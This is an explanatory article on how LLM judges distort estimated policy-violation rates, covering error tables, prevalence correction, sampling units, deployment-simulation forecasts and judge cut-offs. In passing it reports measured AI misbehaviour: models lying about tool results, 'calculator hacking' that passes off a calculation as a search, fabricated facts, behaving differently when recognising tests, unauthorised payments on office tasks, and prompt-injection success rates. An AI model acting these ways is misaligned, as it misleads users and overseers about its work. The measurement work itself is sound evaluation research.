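# Estimating how often a language model breaks policy when another model does the judging

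## How a judge's mistakes enter a violation rate

A violation rate is the share of a language model's outputs that break a written policy, such as a developer's rule against harassment. Developers, auditors and online platforms estimate these rates to learn how often people encounter the behaviour in ordinary use. They cannot read every output, so they usually give the policy to a second language model, the judge, which labels each output in a large sample as a violation or not. They then report the share that the judge flags. This share includes outputs that the judge flagged wrongly and omits violations that it missed. The resulting error depends on the judge and, more than many people expect, on how common violations are.

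Epidemiologists call the true share of cases in a population its prevalence (θ), and people who study model outputs have borrowed the word. Prevalence describes a stated population, such as all the replies a chatbot gave in two weeks, whereas a stress test's failure rate describes a set of prompts that have made models fail before or were written to make them fail. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that a lab should know before release how often a new model will misbehave in real use.

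OpenAI piloted estimates of this kind as an extra check before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and reported them in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model. Staff took recent conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. They estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to check for regressions, meaning a new model that behaves worse than the old one. Seven weeks later, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put the harassment figure for the next model at about 0.056% of turns, or 56 per 100,000.

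Platforms also want to estimate how often what their users post breaks policy. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a Pinterest system that estimates the daily fraction of views that went to violating content. They argue that user reports are a poor substitute because many harms go unreported, some people do not report content they went looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports to track.

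Rarity is also the reason a language model does the labelling. If 0.2% of outputs are violations, a person who reads 1,000 of them will find two on average, and about one time in seven will find none. Many categories are rarer still. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 110.2 cases of disallowed sexual content per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4's production traffic, 63.4 of harassment and 3.7 of unsafe help with self-harm. A person would have to read about 27,000 turns, on average, for each self-harm case. A judge makes it practical to label samples that large. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling became about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than with human review alone, at comparable decision quality, and Williams and colleagues could analyse about 1.3 million conversations.

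### The error table

Each output has a true label, which is the one that an agreed human labelling procedure settles on, and a label from the judge. Crossing the two gives a table with four cells. Take a sample of 100,000 responses of which 200 are violations, and a judge that catches 90% of violations and correctly leaves 99.5% of the other responses alone. On average the table comes out like this:

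| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Not a violation | 499 (false positives) | 99,301 (true negatives) | 99,800 |
| Total | 679 | 99,321 | 100,000 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the rates that describe the judge. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of violations that the judge flags, here 180 / 200 = 90%. Specificity (Sp) is the share of non-violations that it leaves unflagged, 99,301 / 99,800 = 99.5%. The false positive rate (FPR), which always equals 1 − Sp, is the share of non-violations that it flags, 499 / 99,800 = 0.5%.

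Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are violations. From the first column, it is 180 / 679, or about 27%. Nearly three flags in four are wrong, although the judge wrongly flags only one in 200 harmless responses. Because there are 499 times as many harmless responses as violations, even this small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

An analyst with only the judge's labels sees only the bottom row. Estimating how many of the 679 flags are correct requires the judge's error rates, which have to come from human labels on some of the outputs.

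False positives vary widely in how harmful the flagged content is. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor for hateful content on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Staff traced the score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed material, but the policy permits such translations. Dobi and colleagues report that expert reviewers at Pinterest mostly find false positives to be borderline material close to the policy line, so an inflated rate still tracks content that users would rather not see. Dobi and colleagues still count these items as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy. That seems right for any rate named after a policy.

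### The formula for the flagged rate

The flagged rate (p), which epidemiologists call apparent prevalence, has two parts. Violations make up a share θ of the outputs, and the judge flags a fraction Se of them, which contributes Se × θ. Non-violations make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those, which contributes FPR × (1 − θ). Adding the parts gives

p = Se·θ + FPR·(1 − θ).

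With the example's numbers, this is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.005 × 0.998 = 0.0018 + 0.00499 = 0.00679. The judge's violation rate is therefore 0.679%, about 3.4 times the true rate of 0.2%. Precision is the first term divided by the sum, Se·θ / (Se·θ + FPR·(1 − θ)). *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives this formula for diagnostic tests. Precision depends on θ, so it is not a fixed property of a judge.

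Screening tests for disease have the same problem, because they miss some cases and wrongly flag some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how many people are ill. They corrected it by solving the formula above for θ. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that researchers still commonly report raw judge outputs with neither a correction nor a confidence interval.

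Gathering the terms in θ gives p = FPR + (Se − FPR)·θ, a straight line that starts at FPR when θ is zero. A model that never broke the policy would therefore still get a violation rate of 0.5% from the example's judge. The slope, Se − FPR, is Youden's J, which equals 1 for a perfect judge. If Se and FPR are equal, the line is flat and the flagged rate carries no information about prevalence, as the derivation in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows.

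A larger sample does not correct the bias from the judge's mistakes. In the example, the usual 95% confidence interval around the flagged rate runs from about 0.63% to 0.73%, well above the true rate of 0.2%, and labelling ten times as many outputs would only narrow it around the same wrong value. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested such intervals by simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and 1,000 outputs per run. They did 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates. At all but a few of those rates, the interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate.

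The linear relationship also affects regression checks. If the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, subtracting one flagged rate from the other cancels the floor of false flags and leaves the true difference times J (0.895 in the example). Flagged rates understate relative changes much more. If true violations double from 200 to 400, flags rise from 679 to 858, an increase of only 26%, which would not trigger an alarm set for a 50% increase.

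### When violations are rare, false flags dominate

When violations are rare, false positives can distort the measured violation rate more than missed violations can. Dividing the formula by the true rate θ gives the ratio of the flagged rate to the true rate, Se + FPR·(1 − θ)/θ. Poor sensitivity can lower this ratio by at most 1, but for any fixed, nonzero false positive rate, the second term grows without limit as θ approaches zero.

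In the example, a judge that caught only half of the violations would flag 599 outputs instead of 679. One that caught all of them would flag 699, which is slightly further from the true count than 679. Halving the false positive rate instead would lower the count to about 430. Dobi and colleagues consider a case where the prevalence and the false positive rate are both 0.1%. Roughly half of the flags are then false, and with 90% sensitivity the measured rate is about 90% too high. For this reason, they tune the judge's instructions to keep false positives down while maintaining a minimum sensitivity.

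Published rates are often low enough to limit how high the judge's false positive rate can be. False flags cannot outnumber all flags, so when violations are rare, the false positive rate can be at most slightly higher than the flagged rate. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 self-harm cases per 100,000 turns, which implies a specificity above 99.99% on that traffic, far better than that of the running example's judge. Even so, a false positive rate of 2 per 100,000 would account for more than half of those cases. The two system cards' harassment estimates differ by about 9 per 100,000, and a rise of 10 per 100,000 in the false positive rate could produce a gap of that size with no change in the model's behaviour.

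Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against production traffic, which tests whether simulated conversations resemble actual ones. But the same graders labelled both the simulated and the production conversations, so a shared false positive rate would raise the forecast and the outcome together, and the two would still agree. The paper describes its rates as outputs of fixed measurement procedures that "may be imperfect". In some cases the errors may not be common to both sides. OpenAI suspects that its step for removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives in the category of fabricated facts, and may do so at different rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

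### Where the two errors cancel

False flags push the rate up and misses pull it down. As shares of all outputs, the false flags add FPR·(1 − θ) and the misses remove (1 − Se)·θ, so

p − θ = FPR·(1 − θ) − (1 − Se)·θ.

Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for θ gives the prevalence at which the two errors offset each other:

θ* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − Se).

For the example's judge this is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.1), or about 4.8%. At that prevalence 100,000 outputs contain about 4,762 violations; the judge misses 476 of them and wrongly flags 476 other outputs. The total comes out right even though the judge has mislabelled 952 outputs. Below θ* there are more harmless outputs to flag wrongly and fewer violations to miss, so the flagged rate is too high. Above it the balance tips the other way. The same judge, applied to samples of 100,000 with different true rates, gives these results on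 average:

| True prevalence | True flags | False flags | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0.50% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 180 | 499 | 0.68% | 27% |
| 1% | 900 | 495 | 1.40% | 65% |
| 4.8% | 4,286 | 476 | 4.76% | 90% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 400 | 18.4% | 98% |

At 20% prevalence the judge misses 2,000 violations and adds only 400 false flags, so it reports 18.4%. Almost every flag is now correct, but the estimate is too low. Rates near 20% are quite normal on a stress test. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the time on OpenAI's set of difficult harassment prompts, while the estimate for ordinary traffic was around 0.05%. A developer who used the example's judge to measure both rates would understate the first and overstate the second, which would shrink the ratio between them.

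Lee and colleagues derive the same threshold for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In their example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so measured accuracy is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. The equivalent threshold for the error rate is 25%, and the measured error rate is too high below it. Fiedler writes that the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. Strictly, an imperfect judge can also be unbiased when the true prevalence θ equals θ*, but nobody can rely on this without already knowing roughly what θ is.

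The direction of the error therefore varies from judge to judge, even on the same material. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compares four models as judges of whether responses were violations. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses, in Fanar's case by about fourteen to one under one set of instructions and twenty to one under another. ChatGPT did the reverse throughout. On that benchmark, the first three would understate the violation rate and ChatGPT would overstate it. These ratios depend on the benchmark's mix of cases. When violations are very rare, a judge has few to miss but many compliant responses it could wrongly flag, so a judge that mostly missed violations on the benchmark can still report too high a rate.

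### Why 99% agreement can hide a useless estimate

People often justify using a judge by reporting its accuracy, the share of all outputs on which its label matches the human label. In the error table's notation, accuracy is Se·θ + Sp·(1 − θ). When θ is 0.2%, sensitivity has a weight of 0.002 and specificity has a weight of 0.998.

The running example's judge mislabels 519 of 100,000 outputs, so it agrees with the human labels 99.48% of the time, yet it overstates the violation rate more than threefold. A program that never flags anything agrees more often, at 99.8%, but its estimated violation rate is zero. Another judge with 99.8% agreement might miss 100 violations and wrongly flag 100 harmless responses. Its estimate would match the true rate of 0.2%, but half of its flags would be wrong.

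A judge with exactly 99% agreement on this sample will report a violation rate four to six times the true rate. It makes 1,000 mistakes, of which at most 200 can be misses, because there are only 200 violations. If it misses none, it flags 1,200 outputs and reports a rate of 1.2%. If it misses all 200, it flags 800 harmless outputs and reports a rate of 0.8%. The agreement figure alone doesn't show whether the judge found any real violations.

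Agreement also depends on the sample used to measure it. If half of the human-labelled outputs were violations, the example's judge would agree with the labels 94.75% of the time and give a violation rate of 45.25%, about 10% too low. On the sample with 0.2% violations, it agrees with the labels 99.48% of the time, but its estimate is 240% too high.

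## Deciding what to count and which outputs to sample

In the running example, 200 of the 100,000 responses are violations, a rate of 0.2%. To interpret that rate, a reader needs to know what the analyst counted, where the responses came from, which rules applied, and whether other safeguards had already filtered the responses. These choices can change a rate far more than the judge's mistakes do.

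### The unit

Suppose the 100,000 responses come from 20,000 conversations of five responses each, and that 5,000 people had four conversations each. The rate per response is 0.2% however the violations are spread, but the other rates depend on how they cluster:

| How the 200 violations fall | Responses | Conversations with a violation | Users with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each for 200 users | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
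| Ten each for 20 users, filling two conversations apiece | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A developer can use the response rate to measure how often the model fails and the user rate to measure how many people have encountered a failure. Dobi and colleagues count views, which gives more weight to posts that more people see. If 200 of 100,000 posts break the rules but each gets half as many views as an ordinary post, the rate is 0.2% per post but about 0.1% per view.

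The unit counted can also affect how large an improvement looks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response.

Long conversations raise a similar problem. If each response has an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, a conversation with 20 responses has an 18% chance of containing a violation. OpenAI says it checks whether any response in its simulated conversations about mental health violates the policy, which suggests a rate per conversation. But it defines the score as the share of messages that comply, which suggests a rate per message.

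For deliberate attacks, the unit being counted should include the number of attempts, because a single attempt is less likely to succeed than a series of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the security firm Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the model would read while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

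The sampling method has to match the unit in which the rate is reported. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly, so a long conversation was more likely to enter the sample than a short one. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), staff sampled conversations uniformly and regenerated the last reply in each, but reported the result per 100,000 turns. The two methods give the same rate only if violations are equally common in the turns that each is more likely to select. Suppose half of all conversations have one turn and never contain a violation, while the other half have nine turns, each with a 0.1% chance of a violation. The rate per turn is 0.09%, but sampling one turn from each conversation gives 0.05%.

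### The population

The failure rate on hard prompts, the kind used in stress tests, depends on how staff chose them, and it can even rank the categories differently from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues give both rates for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Violations per 100,000 production turns |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
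| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Sexual content was the most common of these violations in production, although GPT-5.4 failed the hard prompts for harassment and violence more often than those for sexual content. Four successive models passed every hard prompt on extremism while the production rate rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. Hard prompts are still useful for finding serious failures that are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary traffic.

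Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, and it labelled 5.4% of production traffic as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the material from conventional evaluations.

"Ordinary traffic" also needs a definition. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with files attached, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that calls the model directly, and the coding agent Codex. Their rates cover only the remaining conversations, and people who don't share their data may well ask for different things.

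### The policy and the safeguards

A change in policy or measurement can look like a change in the model. OpenAI's forecast harassment rate was about 85% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 (8.6 violations per 100,000 turns) than for GPT-5.5 in April (56). But when OpenAI ran both models through the July pipeline, it found no statistically significant change in harassment. It warns that the pipeline had changed too much to compare GPT-5.5's measured production rates with the April forecasts. It had also merged harassment and hate into one category for its hard prompts.

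The severity threshold matters just as much. In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and had a monitor grade misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged actions at severity 3 or above, which a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 tasks (0.063%). It flagged behaviour at severity 1 or 2, such as overstating confidence, in 13.62% of tasks. Either figure could be reported as the rate of misaligned behaviour.

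An analyst must also decide whether to measure the model alone or with its safeguards. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cover the model alone, and the company expects lower rates in production, where other systems also act on disallowed responses. Safeguards can also change comparisons between models. On office tasks that OpenAI designed to invite mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, 5.5 times as often as Astra (18.8% of cases against 3.4%) without the default instructions on when to ask the user for approval. With those instructions, it did so 2.7 times as often (8.0% against 3.0%).

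### How many outputs a rare violation needs

If an analyst draws n outputs independently and a share p of them are violations, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the share of violations in the sample and the share in the population. When the population share p is small, dividing the standard error by p gives roughly 1/√(np), where n is the sample size and np is the number of violations found. Relative precision therefore depends on the number of violations, almost regardless of how many harmless outputs the sample contains. With perfect labels and an estimated rate of 0.2%, 200 violations give a relative standard error of about 7% and a 95% interval from roughly 0.17% to 0.23%.

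Reducing the relative standard error to 10% requires about 100 violations. Finding that many means sampling 50,000 outputs at the example's rate of 0.2%, about 158,000 at GPT-5.4's measured rate for harassment, and about 2.7 million at its measured rate for self-harm.

Comparing two models takes even more data. Suppose the old model commits 200 violations in 100,000 responses and the new one commits 240. The standard error of the difference is about √(200 + 240), or 21, so even with perfect labels this 20% rise is just under two standard errors. The judge in the example would flag about 679 and 715 responses, a difference of 36 with a standard error of 37. Even when false flags cancel on average, their random variation adds enough noise to hide the rise.

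The formula also assumes independent draws. If the analyst samples users and includes all of their outputs, and 20 users account for all 200 violations, the relative uncertainty is closer to 1/√20, or 22%, than to 7%.

When a sample contains no violations at all, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate θ could be without making an empty sample surprising. The chance of finding nothing in n outputs is (1 − θ)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nθ) when θ is small. Setting this to 5% gives nθ = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound is

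θ ≤ 3/n.

If none of 1,000 responses is a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, a range that includes the example's true rate. If none of 100,000 is, the upper bound falls to 0.003%.

Using a judge weakens the bound because the judge may miss violations. The flagged rate is at least Se·θ, the judge's sensitivity times the true violation rate, so zero flags imply only that θ is below 3/(n·Se). That is 3.3/n for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 6/n for one with 50%. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor gave no severity-4 flags, which puts the rate below about 5.5 per 100,000 if the monitor catches every case. OpenAI writes that only false positives and synthetic tests have triggered that level, so there are no real cases for checking the monitor's sensitivity.

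Auditors usually need to see an unknown kind of failure more than once to notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such behaviours. With about 700,000 conversations, this gave a detection threshold of 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times the bound from the 3/n rule. Even a sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Analysts can reach lower rates by sampling risky outputs more heavily and reweighting the results, as described in a later section.

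### Forecasting a rate by replaying conversations

Before release, a new model has no ordinary traffic to sample. OpenAI made its GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 estimates with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Staff sample user turns from the previous model's traffic and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled turn. The new model then writes the next reply, and the share of its replies that a grader flags is the forecast. After release, staff run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

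Williams and colleagues studied 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, spanning August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content or harmful handling of vulnerable users, and nine mostly concerned deception, such as lying about a tool's results. For every category, GPT-5 Thinking read the conversation but labelled only the last reply.

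For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts and statistical tests in March 2026. It revised the forecasts on April 20, after the model's release, and first looked at the production results the next day. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×, meaning that a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 turns, were:

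| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The results did not support the primary hypothesis that these forecasts would beat a naive guess that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives common behaviours more weight, so a few categories had a large influence. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted most against the simulation, while lying about tools counted most in its favour.

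Many rates barely changed between the two models, so the naive guess was hard to improve on. The simulation was more accurate than the naive guess in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the other 9. That is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

The second comparison was with hard prompts. For each of nine content categories, the team used three earlier models to fit a relationship between hard-prompt failures and production rates, then applied it to GPT-5.4. The simulation did better in six of the nine. For non-violent wrongdoing, the hard prompts predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000, the simulation predicted 12.0, and the measured rate was 11.4. The test comparing the two methods gave p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmatory, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates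 after seeing the outcomes. Across three model launches, the simulation also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a content category's rate changed by at least 1.5×, compared with 7 of 13 for hard prompts.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The team then had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a separate sampling pipeline, which OpenAI has since replaced. They estimate that with a perfect environment,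 the largest error would have been about 2.5×.

OpenAI's July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol compared the new model's simulated rates with simulated rates for GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both simulations would tend to cancel. Rates from a replay of GPT-5.5's own traffic differed from its production rates by a median factor of 1.2. The forecast showed two changes that were statistically significant at the 10% level: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI did not correct for multiple comparisons, so up to one category in ten could appear to change by chance alone.

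### What an outside auditor can do

Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public set of a million conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They drew about 100,000 conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply, and compared the rates of flagged replies with those in production.

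The forecasts were rough but informative. In Williams and colleagues' three-model version of the analysis, the average error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent production data. Forecasts from WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could be much further off, with 95% of Sheahan and Carroll's predictions falling between about 11 times too low and 11 times too high.

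The old conversations were a poor guide to behaviour that involves tools or longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to such work than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the models had little chance to misreport a long piece of work.

Auditors also usually cannot see a model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer, but some of OpenAI's categories depend on it. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact if it presents as true something that the reasoning indicates is false. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, hiding the trace from the grader raised the average error for the deception-type categories from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found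 an increase from 3.6× to 4.0×. The increase was larger for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge 15 models from four companies, and acknowledged that it might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairwise rankings. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check could not reveal a preference that both judges share.

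### Why a shared grader hides its own bias

In all of these forecasting tests, the same grader labels both the forecast and the outcome, so agreement between them does not show that either matches the true rate.

Suppose a behaviour truly occurs 2 times per 100,000 turns in the simulation and 20 times in production, and the grader adds 10 false flags per 100,000 to both. The measured rates are then 12 and 30. The forecast was wrong by a factor of 10, but the measured rates differ by a factor of only 2.5. If the behaviour never occurred, both measured rates would be 10 and the forecast would look perfect.

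Missed violations, by contrast, can lower both rates without changing their ratio. A grader that caught half the violations and made no false flags would report 1 and 10, each half the true rate. Comparing the two rates would not reveal the error.

An auditor needs the grader's error rates to separate these cases. Williams and colleagues write that they reused graders OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but their paper, including its appendices, gives no sensitivity or specificity for them. It refers readers to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which has figures for two related graders. A monitor for deception had 81% precision and 84% sensitivity on an internal dataset. A grader of factual claims agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time, and OpenAI's staff found that the grader tended to be right when it and the reviewers disagreed. Neither result gives a false positive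 rate on ordinary traffic, and the 81% precision applies only to a dataset with the same share of deceptive conversations.

The self-harm forecast was 5.5 per 100,000, about 1.5 times the measured rate of 3.7. False flags could hide a larger error. If both rates included 2 false flags per 100,000, the true forecast error would be a factor of about 2.1. If both included 3, it would be a factor of about 3.6.

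The direction of a change is safer, as long as the grader does better than chance and its error rates are the same on both sides of the comparison. Shared false flags also cannot explain the 21-fold error in the calculator-hacking forecast. The forecast was only 1.7 per 100,000, so the rate of shared false flags could not have been higher than that, and subtracting it from both the forecast and the observed rate would make the error larger.

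## Choosing the judge and its cut-off

Comparing a forecast with an outcome cannot reveal errors that the same judge makes in both, so an analyst has to limit those errors when building the judge. A judge consists of a model, the policy text, any examples, the material the model reads, the form of its answer and the rule that turns the answer into a flag. Changing any of these can change the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate.

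### Policy text, examples and context

Traditional moderation classifiers learn a policy from labelled examples, and developers must retrain them when the policy changes. A language model can instead read the policy each time it labels an output. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model built to do this with any policy a developer supplies. Applying several policies at once is harder. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a model counted as correct only if it gave the right label under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this 46.3% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking did it 43.2% of the time.

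The wording of a rule can affect both kinds of error. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, had 23 models check actions proposed by a coding agent, such as deleting files, against 23 rules. Most were decision models, which return a probability for each question without generating text. Each model first read a one-sentence definition of each rule, then the same definition with examples of what the rule does and does not cover. On 1,108 held-out actions, adding the examples raised sensitivity for all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and lowered the false positive rate for 21 of them. For one model, Jev 1.14, sensitivity rose from 89.3% to 98.2% and the false positive rate fell from 2.49% to 0.83%.

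The examples seem to have helped by showing where each rule stops applying. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools with general descriptions, sensitivity on the ten strongest models changed by half a point or less. But language models wrote the test actions and their labels, and the labels followed the fuller version of each rule. Some "misses" under the short definitions may therefore have been reasonable, narrower readings of the rules.

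False positives also add up when a violation means breaking any of several rules. With definitions alone, Jev wrongly flagged 2.49% of individual rule checks, but it flagged 30.6% of the harmless actions for at least one rule. With examples, that share of harmless actions fell to 4.8%.

Rewording a judge's prompt can change the measured rate of harmful answers even when the definition of harm stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and applied them to six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Prompts that differed only in surface wording gave rates up to 20.1 points apart. Most of the variation came from copyright, where the rate varied by 39.6 points; no other category varied by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human labels,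 so the experiment does not show which prompt is most accurate, but it suggests that an analyst who has measured a judge's errors should keep its prompt fixed, word for word.

The judge also needs enough evidence to apply the policy. Some of Beno's rules depended on facts outside the action, such as whether a code repository belonged to the project. Truncating actions to 16 kilobytes lowered sensitivity by 9 to 39 points for 19 of 21 models, although only 20 actions were long enough to test this.

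### Verdicts, scores and reasoning

A judge can return a yes-or-no verdict or a score. If it returns a score, the analyst chooses a cut-off and flags every output that reaches it. The simplest way to get a score is to ask the judge for a number. The judges in *UDHRBench* rated each response from 1 to 9, but Grok's and Gemini's ratings clustered at 1, which leaves little room for adjusting a cut-off.

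The probabilities a model assigns to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next word give a finer score. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared these probabilities with the confidence a model states in its answer. They set each cut-off to flag at most 1% of harmless texts. When QwQ-32B answered without reasoning first, the probabilities caught 30.6% of unsafe texts on average, and stated confidence caught 10.0%. Chegini and colleagues suspect that stated confidence takes too few distinct values to allow a precise cut-off.

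Reasoning before the verdict made the judges more accurate overall but worse at low false positive rates. At a 1% false positive rate, a version of Llama-3-8B trained for safety labelling caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning pushed its scores towards 0 or 1, even for texts it labelled wrongly, so a stricter cut-off could no longer separate false flags from correct ones. In tests of whether answers matched their source documents, averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning generally kept the advantages of both.

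### Moving the cut-off

Raising the cut-off removes correct flags as well as false ones, so sensitivity and the false positive rate fall together. At its default cut-off, the reasoning version of Llama-3-8B caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Sensitivity dropped to 46.0% at a false positive rate of 5%, 32.2% at 3% and 13.8% at 1%.

Suppose the running example's judge also returns a score, and the analyst can keep the current cut-off or choose a stricter one. For 100,000 responses with 200 violations, the results on average are:

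| | Current cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| True flags | 180 | 140 |
| False flags | 499 | 50 |
| Flagged rate | 0.68% | 0.19% |
| Precision | 27% | 74% |
| Youden's J | 0.895 | 0.70 |

The stricter cut-off misses 40 more violations than the current one but removes 449 false flags. Its flagged rate is 5% too low, while the current cut-off's is 240% too high.

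Some of that accuracy is luck, because the 60 missed violations and 50 false flags nearly cancel out. If 2% of responses were violations, the stricter cut-off would give a rate of 1.45% and the current one 2.29%, which is closer. With these error rates, the stricter cut-off gives the more accurate estimate only when prevalence is below about 1.4%. The analyst therefore needs a rough idea of prevalence before choosing a cut-off.

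Finding such a strict cut-off also takes many human labels. A false positive rate of 0.05% means one false flag per 2,000 harmless outputs, so a few hundred labelled outputs are too few to find the cut-off.

### What Youden's J is good for

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing the judge and cut-off with the highest Youden's J. The main reason given is that the expected difference between two models' flagged rates equals J times the difference between their true violation rates. Unlike accuracy or precision, J also does not depend on how many violations the validation set contains. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order.

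Collot and colleagues tested this advice in 100,000 simulated cases, each with three judges and five models. Choosing the judge by balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of the models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. But the models' violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%, so the simulation provides little evidence about rarer violations.

J weights a percentage point of sensitivity the same as a percentage point of false positive rate. In the running example, one point of sensitivity changes 2 labels, while one point of false positive rate changes 998. Choosing by J would therefore keep the current cut-off and its rate of 0.68%.

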